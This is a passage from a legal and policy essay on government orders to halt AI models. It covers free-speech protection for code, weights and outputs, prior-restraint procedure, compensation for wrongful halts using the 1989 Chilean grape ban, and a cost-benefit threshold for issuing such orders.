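- the censor must prove that the Constitution does not protect the film;
- the censor must approve the film or go to court within a short, fixed time, and any restraint before the court rules must be as brief as possible;
- the court must reach a final decision promptly.

As a model, he pointed to a New York law on obscene books that required a judge to rule within two days of the hearing. Three years later, in *Teitel Film Corp. v. Cusack* (1968), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected Chicago's film censorship system, partly because the city could take 50 to 57 days before it went to court.

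### Four things that might be speech

These rules protect a halted model only if stopping it restricts someone's speech. Lawyers have proposed four bases for arguing that it does: the model's code and weights, its outputs, the developer's design choices, and the users' right to receive information.

The code cases began with encryption. In *Bernstein* (1999), a professor challenged an export rule that required him to get a licence before publishing his encryption program. A federal appeals court in San Francisco held that his source code was expressive because cryptographers use such code to state ideas precisely and check each other's work. The court later withdrew the opinion for a rehearing that never took place. In *Junger* (2000), another appeals court protected source code more broadly and compared it to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians can.

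Judge Cheryl Krause (2026) rejected that comparison for a third appeals court in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, a case about computer files for 3D-printing guns. She wrote that the First Amendment covers code only when somebody uses it to communicate ideas, not when it is purely functional. A court must therefore look at what kind of code it is, who uses it, how and why they use it, and what it communicates. Defense Distributed lost because it had not described its files well enough for the judges to apply this test. It has asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, and New Jersey filed its opposition on 25 November, according to the docket for *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (U.S. Supreme Court, 2026).

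Weights have a weaker claim to protection as speech than source code under Krause's test, because they are produced by training rather than written line by line, and people can understand very little by reading them. But researchers study weights to learn how models work. A developer that publishes weights for this purpose could offer the kind of evidence that Defense Distributed left out.

Scholars disagree most sharply about whether the First Amendment protects a model's outputs. In *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024), Peter Salib, a law professor who also advises the Center for AI Safety, argues that nobody with First Amendment rights is speaking when a model answers. In his view, the model has no constitutional rights, and the answer isn't its developer's speech because the system can say almost anything, including things the developer has never considered or would reject. Nor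 is it the user's speech, since the user asked a question to get something other than their own words. A company can't count as the speaker either, because its speech rights derive from those of the people in it. Salib accepts that people still have an interest in hearing a model's answers and in using it to write, but he thinks laws that burden those interests should face a milder test than laws against speech itself.

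A law that restricts speech because of its message usually faces strict scrutiny, so the government must show a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means. Intermediate scrutiny is much easier to satisfy because it requires only an important interest and a reasonable fit between the law and its aim.

An essay in Lawfare argues, in reply to Salib, that a developer guides its model much as a publisher guides a newspaper. The developer chooses the training data and uses human feedback to shape the answers, even if it cannot foresee each one. Salib's argument is more convincing for a single unexpected answer than for a model's general character, which developers now plan in detail. Anthropic, for example, publishes a long document about the values it wants Claude to have and uses it in training.

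Free speech groups worry mostly about what the government could do if Salib is right. FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) warns of "almost limitless power" over what AI systems may tell people. The EFF, a digital rights group, gives the example of a ban on chatbots that criticise the administration. Salib's milder test might well stop such a ban, since users have an interest in hearing the criticism, but only if judges applied the test fairly strictly.

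Branum (2026), in *If AI Outputs Aren’t Speech, Who Has to Prove They’re Human?*, raises a different problem. If the law protects human words but not a model's, somebody has to tell them apart, and no existing tool does this reliably. Websites might then make everyone prove they are human before posting. This is a serious objection to a general rule about online text, but it matters less for a halt order, because everyone knows which company's model the government has stopped.

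### What courts have said since 2025

The first prominent ruling came in May 2025 in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* Megan Garcia sued after the death of her 14-year-old son, who had talked with a chatbot for months. The company argued that the First Amendment barred her claims. Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss them and wrote that she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech", as Courthouse News reported.

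The ruling went less far than that sentence suggests. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, points out that she added the words "at this stage", which left her free to change her mind after seeing more evidence. She also let the company rely on its users' right to receive the chatbot's words. The parties settled in January 2026, so she never had to settle the matter. A Georgia state court had meanwhile suggested that a chatbot's output could be expressive speech, according to Davis+Gilbert's *Are AI Chatbots Protected by the First Amendment?*

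OpenAI's free speech defence in a lawsuit over a shooting at Florida State University raises the same issue. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reported in October 2026 that the widow of a man who died in the attack was asking a federal court to reject it. However, these are claims for damages, and a ruling that a company may have to pay for a harmful answer would not let officials stop all its answers in advance.

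The most useful precedents on design choices concern social media. The Supreme Court said in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that a platform can exercise editorial judgement when it decides which posts to show. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) extends this reasoning to AI developers. Corbin Barthold of NetChoice, a trade association, made a similar case at a September panel in Congress, which NetCaucus (2026) transcribed. His examples included whether a model has a sense of humour and how firmly it disagrees with its user. Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, who spoke before him, said that some of what developers do is expressive but a lot of it is not.

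Judges are struggling to draw that line. In August 2026 a federal court in San Jose treated a platform's decision to block content as protected speech, but not its decision to recommend content, according to Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026), which strongly criticises the ruling. Even if a developer's choice to give a model a sense of humour is protected, the developer would have to show that an order to stop the model from hacking hospitals significantly interferes with that choice.

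Users' right to receive information is the strongest basis for a challenge, because it doesn't depend on treating the model or its developer as a speaker. Barthold observed that Americans have a right to read Aristotle, who has no First Amendment rights. Judges also apply the principle to online services. In February 2026, a federal judge blocked a Virginia law on social media partly because its age checks burdened users' access to protected speech, according to Law360's *Judge: Va. Social Media Monitoring Law Places ‘Burdens On Protected Speech’* (2026).

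According to the Harvard Law Review essay, Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer, has already made a similar argument in a lawsuit, claiming that Fable and its outputs are "informational materials", which Congress exempted from the president's emergency economic powers.

Users lost in the TikTok case, however. The Supreme Court assumed that the law burdened speech, applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld it. The justices accepted that Congress was worried about China collecting data, not about what people said in their videos.

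### Training, access and published weights

A training run is the easiest of these activities to halt without restricting speech, because it has no audience yet and consists mainly of computers doing arithmetic. A model in training may also act on other computers, but nobody has a free speech right to break into a server, even by sending commands in words.

The Supreme Court took a similar view in *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), where New York officials wanted to close an adult bookshop because people were using it for prostitution. The Court held that the First Amendment did not prevent the closure, since the state objected to the prostitution and not to the books. Closing a business always stops any speech inside it, but that alone does not make the closure censorship.

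A developer could answer with a 1983 case in which the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on the ink and paper that newspapers use, even though ink and paper are not speech. Training is arguably to a chatbot what ink is to a newspaper. But Minnesota had singled out the press, while an order based on a model's ability to attack computers would address a danger. The developer would have a much better argument if officials stopped a training run because they expected the finished model to express political views they opposed. Judge Rita Lin's finding that the Pentagon had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism shows that a court will look at officials' real motives.

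Closing a public model is harder to defend. Millions of people lose answers about medicine, law and politics so that officials can stop a few dangerous ones. If the law treats this as a burden on users' speech, a judge will ask why the developer could not disable one ability or filter one subject. Even Judge Warren blocked only the technical passages of Morland's article.

Publishing a model's weights is the hardest case, because both sides' arguments are strongest there. The developer is trying to give something to the public, as Bernstein was, and other researchers will learn from it. But the same file also lets a criminal run the model. Since nobody can recall published copies, officials have to decide before they know whether anyone will misuse the model. If they forbid publication, researchers may lose access to a harmless model.

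A court could let the developer publish a paper about its methods, test results and perhaps training code, while blocking release of the weights. This would protect most of what the developer wants to say. It would not satisfy researchers who need to examine the model itself, and it might not work for long if another company published a similar model, much as the publication of Hansen's letter undermined the 1979 injunction.

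### A halt that no judge reviews for weeks

If *Freedman* applies, the FRONTIER Act's provisional order would probably fail, because it can keep a model offline for up to 45 days without ordinary court review, and the government would never have to go to court. That is only slightly shorter than Chicago's 50 to 57 days, and Chicago had to go to a judge afterwards. The secretary would have to support the order with evidence, but at a hearing run by the secretary's own department. Brennan wanted an independent judge because he did not trust an agency to correct itself.

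Defenders of such an order would reply that it targets what a model does, not ideas. This matters because the Supreme Court has limited *Freedman* to censorship based on content. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), it held that a city requiring permits for large park events, whatever their message, need not follow *Freedman*'s procedure. The city still needed clear standards and effective judicial review of its decisions. A halt order that nobody can ordinarily challenge for weeks might fail even this easier test.

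Export rules partly support the distinction between function and ideas. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* explains that these rules define controlled technical information by what it helps people build, whether an engineer or a model produced it. The Law Reform Institute asked models from four leading American developers simple questions, and every model produced information that the rules on military technology would probably control. The testers did not build anything to check whether the answers were right.

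But Morland's article was also dangerous because of what it might help people build, and Warren still treated the injunction as a prior restraint. Calling information functional therefore does not take it outside the First Amendment. A court may reach the same conclusion about Minnesota's ban on "nudification" tools, which use AI to undress people in photographs. xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, sued in July 2026 to block the ban. Mike Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, condemns the tools but considers the law far too broad to survive.

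*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a case about software that unlocked copy-protected DVDs, offers a better dividing line. The appeals court upheld a ban on distributing the software because it gave instructions to a computer, and the need for a user's click did not make those instructions communication with a person. On this view, an agent that sends attack commands to a hospital's servers is functioning as a machine, so officials who stop it are regulating conduct. A chatbot that explains how to grow a virus gives information to a person, who must understand it and decide to act. An order against the chatbot therefore resembles the one against *The Progressive*, even though the possible harm may be greater.

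The same model can often both answer questions and carry out attacks, and an order that shuts it down completely will stop both. Congress could avoid much of this uncertainty by following *Freedman* whether or not the Constitution requires it. It could adapt the Senate's rejected 1970 plan for factories, so that an order would lapse after 72 hours unless a judge extended it. The government moved even faster over the hydrogen bomb article, suing the day after it learned that the magazine would publish.

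## The Chilean grapes of 1989 and who pays for a mistaken order

A quick court ruling can put a wrongly halted model back online, but it doesn't compensate the developer for lost time. Chilean fruit growers spent six years trying to recover similar losses from the US government and got nothing.

### Two grapes in Philadelphia

On 2 March 1989 an anonymous caller told the US embassy in Santiago that fruit bound for the United States would contain cyanide. The Customs Service held all Chilean fruit over the weekend, until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decided the call was a hoax. After a second call, the FDA increased its inspections. According to *Food Tampering* (1990), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, inspectors had examined about 1,200 crates by 12 March, when one inspector noticed three odd-looking grapes on a ship in Philadelphia.

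Two of the grapes had puncture marks with white rings around them. A laboratory mashed both and measured about 0.003 milligrams of cyanide, thousands of times less than a fatal dose, although the testing had used up some of the poison. A second laboratory, in Cincinnati, tested the leftover mash and the third grape and could not confirm the finding.

FDA Commissioner Frank Young had both results in the early hours of 13 March. He barred all Chilean fruit from entering the country, told shops to clear it from their shelves and urged people to throw away what they had at home. Charles Gillespie, then the US ambassador to Chile, recalled in an interview that Young telephoned him and admitted, "I'm not sure that this is the right thing to do" (ADST, 2017). But Young felt he had no choice. Someone had already killed Americans by poisoning Tylenol, a painkiller, and nobody knew how many other grapes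 might contain cyanide.

It was also unclear how the ban could end. The Los Angeles Times' *Cyanide Traces Lead U.S. to Seize All Chilean Fruit* quoted an FDA spokesman who feared it might last all season, because the agency would have to prove there was no poison anywhere in tons of fruit. It lasted five days. The FDA and Chile agreed that inspectors hired by the industry would examine 5% of the fruit under FDA supervision. The inspectors would have had a 95% chance of missing a single poisoned crate, so the FDA was accepting some risk. Officials who lift a halt on an AI model will also have to accept some risk, since no set of tests can cover everything users might ask it.

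Inspectors found no more cyanide. Chilean exporters put the cost to their country at $333 million, a figure that GAO did not check. Some of the losses arose because Canada and Saudi Arabia stopped buying Chilean fruit in response to the FDA's alert. Other governments might likewise block an AI model after an American halt order, and they would not have to lift their bans when the order ended.

The growers doubted there had ever been cyanide in the grapes. The fruit did not look like the grapes the FDA had injected in its own experiments, and they did not believe the poison could have survived a 13-day voyage. Perishable Pundit, a trade website, describes later tests at the University of California, Davis, which suggested that either the poison got into the grapes while the FDA had them or the test was wrong. GAO disagreed. It hired four outside consultants, who judged the testing sound, and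 cited experiments in which injected fruit kept its cyanide. GAO's review was more thorough, but the consultants could not retest the two grapes because the laboratory had used them up.

### Why the growers lost

Nobody can sue the US government without its consent. The Federal Tort Claims Act gives that consent for many careless acts by federal employees, such as a postal driver running a red light. The Act makes an exception for "discretionary functions", decisions that the law leaves to an official's judgement and that involve weighing public policy. The exception applies even if the official judged badly.

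About 2,400 growers and exporters first had to file individual claims with the FDA, which rejected all of them, according to *Case of Sour Grapes Shows Suing the FDA Doesn't Pay*. In court, they blamed the laboratory instead of Young, arguing that the technicians should have saved part of the punctured grapes for a second test, as the FDA's own manual required, and that mashing a grape involves no public policy.

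Seven of the thirteen judges who heard the appeal ruled against the growers. Judge Stapleton (1995), in *Fisher Bros. Sales, Inc. v. United States of America*, wrote that Young's decision had caused the losses, whatever the laboratory had done. He reasoned that deciding when evidence is good enough to act on is itself a policy choice. If a wrong choice could cost the government an almost unlimited sum, the next commissioner would find it safest to wait for better data, and people might die in the meantime. Because the court assumed that the growers' version of the facts was true, no judge decided whether the grapes had contained cyanide.

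The six dissenters replied that liability would make laboratories careful without making commissioners timid. They compared the case to one in which the U.S. Supreme Court let a polio victim sue over a vaccine that officials had allegedly approved in violation of mandatory rules. The dissenters were right that testing a grape is science, not policy. But a court would still have had to work out what Young would have done without the positive result, and one technician's mistake might have cost taxpayers $333 million.

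A developer whose model went offline because of a botched government test would probably lose for the same reason. It would have a better chance if officials had skipped a compulsory step. Under the FRONTIER Act, for example, the secretary must apply any published assessment methods before making the finding for a final order, and has no discretion to ignore them. Even then, the developer would have to show that a private person would be liable for similar conduct, which would be difficult because private people do not issue halt orders.

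In the Chicago poultry case, the Supreme Court relied on the possibility of suing the inspectors themselves, but that remedy is no longer much help against federal officials. Since 1988 the government has generally replaced the employee as defendant in lawsuits over careless work, and it can then use the exception.

### A takings claim

The Fifth Amendment also requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use. A restriction on how owners use their property can be severe enough to count as a taking. To decide whether it is, judges usually weigh the economic harm to the owner, the owner's expectations when investing, and the character of the government's action.

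Tomato growers tried this argument after the FDA warned in June 2008 that certain raw tomatoes appeared to be linked to a salmonella outbreak. The FDA withdrew the warning in July, and the link turned out to be false, but the growers said their crop had lost nearly all its value. In *DiMare Fresh, Inc. v. United States*, Judge Wallach (2015) wrote for a federal appeals court that the warning had not taken the growers' property, because they were still free to sell their tomatoes. Seaside Farm in South Carolina sought $15 million over the same outbreak, according to Food Safety News' *Another tomato grower loses claim regarding 2008 outbreak* (2016). It sued for negligence and lost under the discretionary function exception, as its lawyers, Speights and Solomons (2017), told the Supreme Court in an unsuccessful appeal.

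A halted developer would have a better case than the tomato growers, because it would not be free to sell. Wallach distinguished a warning from an order not to sell, which keeps the supplier out of the market. He also cited earlier rulings in which a threatening letter, or government pressure on someone else to end a contract, could support a takings claim. An informal demand that a developer withdraw its model might therefore also support a claim if it was coercive enough.

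But Wallach also repeated that governments have the "greatest leeway" to act without paying when they protect public health and safety. Showing that the danger was imaginary doesn't help a developer, since he called the question of whether the FDA was right "academic" to a takings claim. The developer must also accept that the order was authorised. If officials exceeded their powers, a court can stop them, but their actions don't legally count as a taking. A developer that argues in one court that an order was illegal may therefore undermine its claim for compensation in another.

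The length of the halt matters too. The Supreme Court held in 1987 that the government must pay for a taking even if it later lifts the restriction. But in 2002 the Court refused to treat a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe as automatically a taking. The Fable order lasted 18 days, which looks short by comparison. A developer could answer that a frontier model may be obsolete within a year, while land keeps its value for decades, but judges have not yet had to decide whether that matters.

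### Indemnities, private bills and bonds

Congress can avoid these difficulties by promising payment in a statute, as it did for pesticides. Under the U.S. Code's *Indemnities* section, owners of a suspended pesticide can recover what their stock cost them, up to its market value, but not their lost profits. The section is meant to pay for stock that has become useless, not for wrongful orders. Owners qualify only if EPA goes on to cancel the product's registration, so they get nothing if EPA suspends a product by mistake and then allows it back on the market.

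Farmers who bought the pesticide to use it are paid from a standing federal fund, while most manufacturers have to wait for Congress to appropriate money for their case. Manufacturers also lose their claim if they knew of facts that disqualified the product and kept making it without telling EPA. An AI law could copy this rule and refuse payment to a developer that hid a dangerous test result.

Congress can also compensate a named person or company by passing a private bill. The bill can pay for any kind of loss, but it must pass both chambers and usually needs the president's signature, so a developer would usually need the approval of the same administration that had halted its model. Foreign victims can ask their own governments to negotiate. Chile tried this after the FDA rejected its official claim, according to *Exploracion sobre las negociaciones entre Estados Unidos y Chile*.

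A private party that seeks an early injunction puts up money, called a bond. Requiring the federal government to post one too would give a developer only limited protection, because the restrained party can usually recover no more than the bond's amount, which the judge has to set before anyone knows how large the losses will be.

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act contains no compensation clause. The text from Rep. Trahan's office, *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), lets a developer ask a court to declare an unauthorised restriction unlawful or to block it, but does not mention damages. A developer halted under the bill could still bring a takings claim, but it would face the problems just described.

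### Whether the government should pay

The Chilean growers lived abroad, could not vote in American elections and competed with growers in California. The economist Engel concludes in *Poisoned Grapes, Mad Cow, and Protectionism* that the ban was possibly protectionist. Even if it was not, American officials had little reason to give the growers' losses much weight. An AI developer that the White House dislikes is in a similar position, and a duty to compensate it for a mistaken order would give officials a reason to take its losses seriously.

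This only works if officials care about the bill. A secretary who halts a model doesn't pay personally, and if the money comes from the Treasury, the department loses nothing either. Taking it from the department's own budget would give the secretary a reason to care, but it would also cause the hesitation that Stapleton feared.

The compensation clause that the Center for AI Policy proposed may make developers more willing to cooperate. But compensation can also reward a company for creating the danger. Fear of an expensive halt is one reason for a developer to spend more on safeguards before it releases a model, and that reason would disappear if the government covered the whole loss.

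A developer's loss can also be much larger than the country's. When customers switch to a competitor during a halt, the competitor gains some of the money the developer loses. Officials who had to pay the developer in full would therefore treat the halt as more expensive than it was for the country.

### Four ways to pay for a 20-day halt

Suppose a model brings in $40 million a day, and its developer saves $10 million a day in computing costs while the model is offline. A halt then costs the developer $30 million a day, or $600 million over 20 days. The table shows what the developer would receive under four designs, depending on what a later review finds:

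| Design | The danger was real | Officials made a reasonable mistake | The order was baseless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full payment for every halt | $600 million | $600 million | $600 million |
| Full payment for baseless orders only | Nothing | Nothing | $600 million |
| Up to $10 million a day, unless the danger was real | Nothing | $200 million | $200 million |
| An industry pool that covers half the loss, unless the danger was real | Nothing | $300 million | $300 million |

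Full payment for every halt is the simplest design, because nobody has to argue about who was right. But it would also give $600 million to a developer whose model was about to cause a disaster, which would be hard to defend to taxpayers.

Paying compensation only for baseless orders protects officials who act on reasonable evidence and penalises the government for abusing its power. But under this rule the Chilean growers would have received nothing if GAO was right about the test. The government would also have a strong reason to spend years in court denying that an order was baseless.

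A cap makes the cost predictable. In this example the capped payment covers a third of the loss, but a small company losing $1 million a day would be fully compensated. This is sensible, because small companies are the most likely to go bankrupt before the halt ends.

An industry pool spares taxpayers, but officials would have no financial reason to avoid mistakes. If one such mistake happened every five years, developers would together have to contribute $60 million a year, and competitors that gained customers during a halt would help pay for it. Careful developers would also subsidise reckless ones unless the riskiest paid more, which would require measuring each developer's risk.

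Three of the four designs depend on deciding afterwards whether the danger was real. That was impossible with the grapes, but a model can be copied and tested again. Congress could require officials and the developer to preserve the exact model version, prompts and settings that led to the order, so that independent experts could repeat the test months later.

Lost income is a poor measure of compensation for a halted training run, because nobody knows what the finished model would have earned. Paying the developer's costs, as under the pesticide law, would be easier. Renting 100,000 chips at $2.50 each per hour costs $6 million a day, or $120 million for 20 idle days.

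A capped design could also leave the first three days uncompensated, so that a mistaken 20-day halt would cost the government $170 million. Under that rule, Young could have cleared the shelves in the middle of the night without worrying about the bill until the fourth day, when he knew more and was deciding how long to keep the fruit out.

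## How much evidence should be enough

The FDA could ban all of a country's fruit because of two suspect grapes, while the Labor Department needs a judge's order to stop work in a deadly factory. Neither rule is obviously wrong, because the right amount of evidence depends on how much harm would come from halting something safe and how much from failing to halt something dangerous.

### The cases side by side

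| Order or law | Trigger | Evidentiary threshold | Who decides | First independent review | Expiry | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable and Mythos, 2026 | Risk of use by foreign military intelligence | None stated | Secretary of Commerce | None in 18 days | None | Anthropic and its customers |
| Chicago poultry, 1906 | Food unfit to eat | An inspector's opinion | City inspectors | A later suit for damages | None, since destruction is final | The owner, unless it wins the suit |
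| Emergency pesticide ban | Serious harm before a hearing could finish | Substantial likelihood | EPA | Six weeks in *Dow v. Blum*, never for Dacthal | 90 days, unless EPA moves to cancel | Makers and growers, with some payment for useless stock |
| Mine withdrawal order | Death or serious injury before anyone can fix the danger | Reasonable expectation | A mine inspector | A prompt hearing, with no set day | None, but it ends when the danger does | The mine operator |
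| Factory injunction | Death or serious injury before ordinary enforcement | Enough to persuade a judge | A federal judge | Before the order | Five days if the employer had no notice | The employer |
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | Privacy violations and urgency | The company must prove compliance | The Garante's president | None before the service returned | 30 days, unless the board ratifies | OpenAI and its Italian users |
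| Meta in Brazil, 2024 | Likely violation and irreparable harm | "Strong indications" | The ANPD | None in 59 days | Lasted until Meta agreed to a plan | Meta |
| Center for AI Policy draft, 2024 | AI-related risk to national security | The President's declaration | The President | Congress, if the emergency is to outlast a year | One year | Developers |
| FRONTIER Act | Present or impending catastrophic risk | Preliminary determination, later "adequate evidence" | Secretary of Commerce | After a final order, which may come as late as day 45 | 45 days, then 90 at a time | The developer |
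| AI Kill Switch Act | A covered incident | The department's determination | Department of Homeland Security | A court petition from the first day, with no deadline for a ruling | None | The developer |
| *The Progressive*, 1979 | Grave and irreparable harm from publication | Enough to persuade a judge | A federal judge | Before the order | None, but the government gave up after six months | The magazine |
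| Chilean fruit, 1989 | Suspected cyanide | One unconfirmed test | FDA commissioner | None before the ban ended | None, but it lasted five days | The growers |

OpenAI's pauses are missing because no government ordered them. *Ralls* is missing because it mainly concerns what evidence a company may see.

The target bears most of the loss in nearly every row. No row includes a minimum probability of harm, and "substantial", "reasonable" and "material" could each mean 5% or 50%.

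Independent review also tends to come too late to matter. No court decided whether Fable, Dacthal or the grapes were dangerous, or whether the Garante was right about ChatGPT in 2023, because the officials relented or the company gave in first. The initial decision was therefore the only one that counted, and a strict standard at a later hearing would have done little for these companies.

The cases differ most in how they limit the harm from a wrong first decision. A mine operator can end the order by fixing the danger, and the factory law requires a judge. The Fable order had no comparable safeguard, so it depended entirely on Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's judgement.

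Few of these laws require officials to weigh what the public loses during a halt, though pesticide law does so explicitly. The FRONTIER Act directs its private verifiers to check that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. The bill's halt power includes no such comparison, so the secretary could stop a model without considering its benefits.

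### When a halt is worth its cost

Officials should halt a model if the harm they expect to prevent is larger than the cost of the halt:

p × e × L > C

A halt is justified when p × e × L is at least C. Here p is the probability that the harm will happen without a halt, e is the share of the harm that a halt would prevent, L is the loss if the harm happens, and C is the cost of halting. Dividing both sides by e × L gives the lowest probability that justifies a halt, C ÷ (e × L). Judge Learned Hand made a similar comparison in a 1947 case about a drifting barge, to decide whether its owner had been careless.

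The cost of a halt, C, should be the cost to the whole country, not just to the developer. Suppose that cost is $10 million a day, so a 20-day halt costs $200 million. If the halt would prevent half the harm, a $1 billion harm justifies it only when p, the probability of the harm without a halt, is above 40%. For a $100 billion harm, equivalent to 10,000 deaths if each life is valued at $10 million, p only has to be above 0.4%.

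Changing the order changes the answer:

| Order | C | e | Lowest p for a $1 billion harm | Lowest p for a $100 billion harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model, 20 days | $200 million | 0.5 | 40% | 0.4% |
| Whole model, 3 days | $30 million | 0.4 | 7.5% | 0.075% |
| One tool, 20 days | $20 million | 0.4 | 5% | 0.05% |
| Whole model, 20 days, when rival models can do the same | $200 million | 0.05 | No probability is high enough | 4% |

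A shorter or narrower order needs less evidence because it costs less, but only if it still prevents most of the harm. Three days may be enough to block the accounts behind an attack, but would achieve little if the repair took six weeks. In that case, e might fall as fast as C, leaving the threshold unchanged.

The benefit of each extension should also exceed its added cost. In the table, lengthening the three-day order to 20 days costs another $170 million and raises e by only 0.1. For a $100 billion harm, the extra 17 days are worth it only if p is above 1.7%. If p is 1%, the 20-day halt is better than doing nothing, but the three-day halt is better than either.

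The FRONTIER Act's trigger starts at $1 billion of property damage. With these numbers, a 20-day shutdown to prevent a harm of that size makes sense only if the harm has a nearly 50% chance of happening, but the bill requires only a "material" risk. A secretary could therefore issue an order that meets the bill's standard but does more damage than it prevents.

Officials won't know p to within a factor of ten, and sometimes not to within a factor of a hundred, but the formula can still show which disagreement matters. Anthropic argued that other public models could do what the jailbroken Fable did, which amounts to claiming that e was close to zero. If that was right, the order could have achieved almost nothing even if the government was entirely correct about the danger. Officials can often check e faster than p by trying the same prompts on competing models.

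### What a failed test proves

An official who reads a positive result from a 90% accurate test as a 90% chance of danger will overestimate the risk if few of the suspected models are dangerous. Suppose ten of 2,000 suspected models are dangerous, and a test catches 90% of the dangerous ones but wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones. It would flag nine dangerous models and about 100 safe ones, so only about 8% of the flagged models would be dangerous.

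That is well short of probable cause on most readings, but it may be enough to act on. Suppose a dangerous model has a one-in-ten chance of causing a disaster if nobody stops it. Given the flag, p is then about 0.8%. That is high enough to justify the three-day halt, but not the 17-day extension, if the disaster would cost $100 billion. It justifies none of the orders in the table if the disaster would cost $1 billion.

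A second test during those three days would settle most cases, if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. If it is equally accurate and also flags the model, the chance that the model is dangerous rises to about 62% and p to about 6%, which is enough to justify the extension. If the second test finds nothing, the chance falls below 1%, p falls below 0.1%, and officials should lift the order. Running the same prompts again would help much less, because prompts that produced a wrong result the first time would probably do so again.

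Nobody knows the real base rate, the share of models that are dangerous before any testing, and there are too few frontier models to measure it. In *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026), Neil Chilson points to a recent three-month period with six model releases. At that pace, if officials tested every release and the same numbers held, they would halt a safe model about once every ten months and a dangerous one about once every nine years. Even if each false alarm cost only $30 million, the public might stop believing the alarms before a real one came. The FRONTIER Act would require the secretary to report the outcome of every order and hearing to Congress twice a year, which would at least show how often the alarms had been false.

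### Arguments from precaution

Many people who want officials to act on thin evidence think that failing to act when necessary would be far worse than acting needlessly. The researcher Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, calls the stakes of overregulating AI "minuscule" compared with those of underregulating it. She also thinks a society that stopped developing AI would be unlikely to forget to start again.

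The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI companies to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, who should stop the car rather than just slow down because he cannot see the edge. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, adds that even a driver who knows where the edge is should brake early, because the brakes may work less well than expected. OpenAI's automatic shutdown, for example, failed in September when the company needed it.

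Braking distance is a good reason for officials to count the time a shutdown takes when they judge how near a danger is. The rest of the argument is about AI development in general and fits emergency orders less well. If L is human extinction and officials value it at $1,000 trillion, the 20-day halt is worth ordering whenever the risk is above one in 2.5 million. No test can tell whether a particular model is above or below that line, so officials could halt every frontier model at any time. Judge Robert Warren's "disparity of risk" had the same flaw in the hydrogen bomb case. Anyone who believes the risk is that large has an argument for a general limit, such as the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted, which does not depend on catching one company's model in time.

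Critics of precaution reply that stopping could also be a disaster. The pseudonymous wolajacy (2026) argues in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* that AI investment depends on momentum, so a pause would probably cause an AI winter, a long period with little money or progress. Wolajacy also considers never building superintelligence worse than a moderate risk of extinction. Leicht (2026) argues more mildly in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that halting AI progress and resuming later from a worse position looks like a blunder.

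These objections concern an industry-wide pause, and one company's experience suggests that a short halt does not have such effects. While the Fable order was in force, FutureSearch put the median date for Anthropic's stock market debut at 15 December. It thought the chance of a debut before late May 2027 had fallen from 88% to 78%. Anthropic went public on 19 November and raised $81 billion, the largest such sale on record (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). The 18-day halt evidently did not keep investors away, but they might have been more reluctant if the order had lasted into the autumn or if halts had become routine.

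### Costs that are easy to leave out

The calculation must also include what defenders lose. The security experts' open letter about Fable had nearly 150 signatures by 16 June, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models* notes that the signatories did not deny that the models could write working exploits. Edgard Capdevielle, who runs the security company Nozomi Networks, told SC Media that defenders should assume their adversaries already have frontier models or something almost as powerful, and that only defenders have to obey the policy.

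If he is right, e can be negative. Suppose a halt prevents $100 million in expected damage by attackers, but hospitals and banks fix their security flaws more slowly without the model and lose an extra $120 million. The halt would be a mistake even if it cost the developer nothing. Officials could avoid much of that extra loss by leaving the model available to vetted defenders, as Lutnick eventually did with Mythos. This objection is weak when a model is carrying out attacks by itself, since stopping it takes away something the attackers cannot easily replace.

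A halt may also prevent less than it seems to because competitors may continue. According to the passage by Dario Amodei in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If officials stop one company because they fear what its next model could do, another company may build a similar model within months.

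In *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues argue that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. That is plausible if the whole American industry slows for years. A 20-day order against one developer would hardly affect what China can copy, because other American developers' models would still be available.

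The formula also assumes that officials want to get the answer right. An official who wants to punish a company can choose a high p. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with hacking abilities comparable to Fable's. When Lutnick lifted the order, he wrote that the government had spent two weeks making sure of Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026). "Alignment" is broad enough to mean either a repaired filter or a political concession.

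A higher threshold would not stop such an official, who could overstate the evidence to meet it. A second decision-maker whom the official cannot dismiss would be a better safeguard. Rules set before an emergency also help. Frazier and Rozenshtein write that in May the White House called off the signing of a voluntary testing order about three hours before the ceremony, after David Sacks phoned the president. They predicted that without a settled process, the first serious AI cyber threat would produce a hurried overreaction. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic came 17 days later.

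An unnecessary halt does much less harm than a failure to halt when the possible disaster is huge, the halt is short and no other model could do the same damage. But if rivals offer the same ability, or defenders need the model as much as attackers do, waiting a few days for better evidence may be the cautious choice.

### What six weeks of delay would buy

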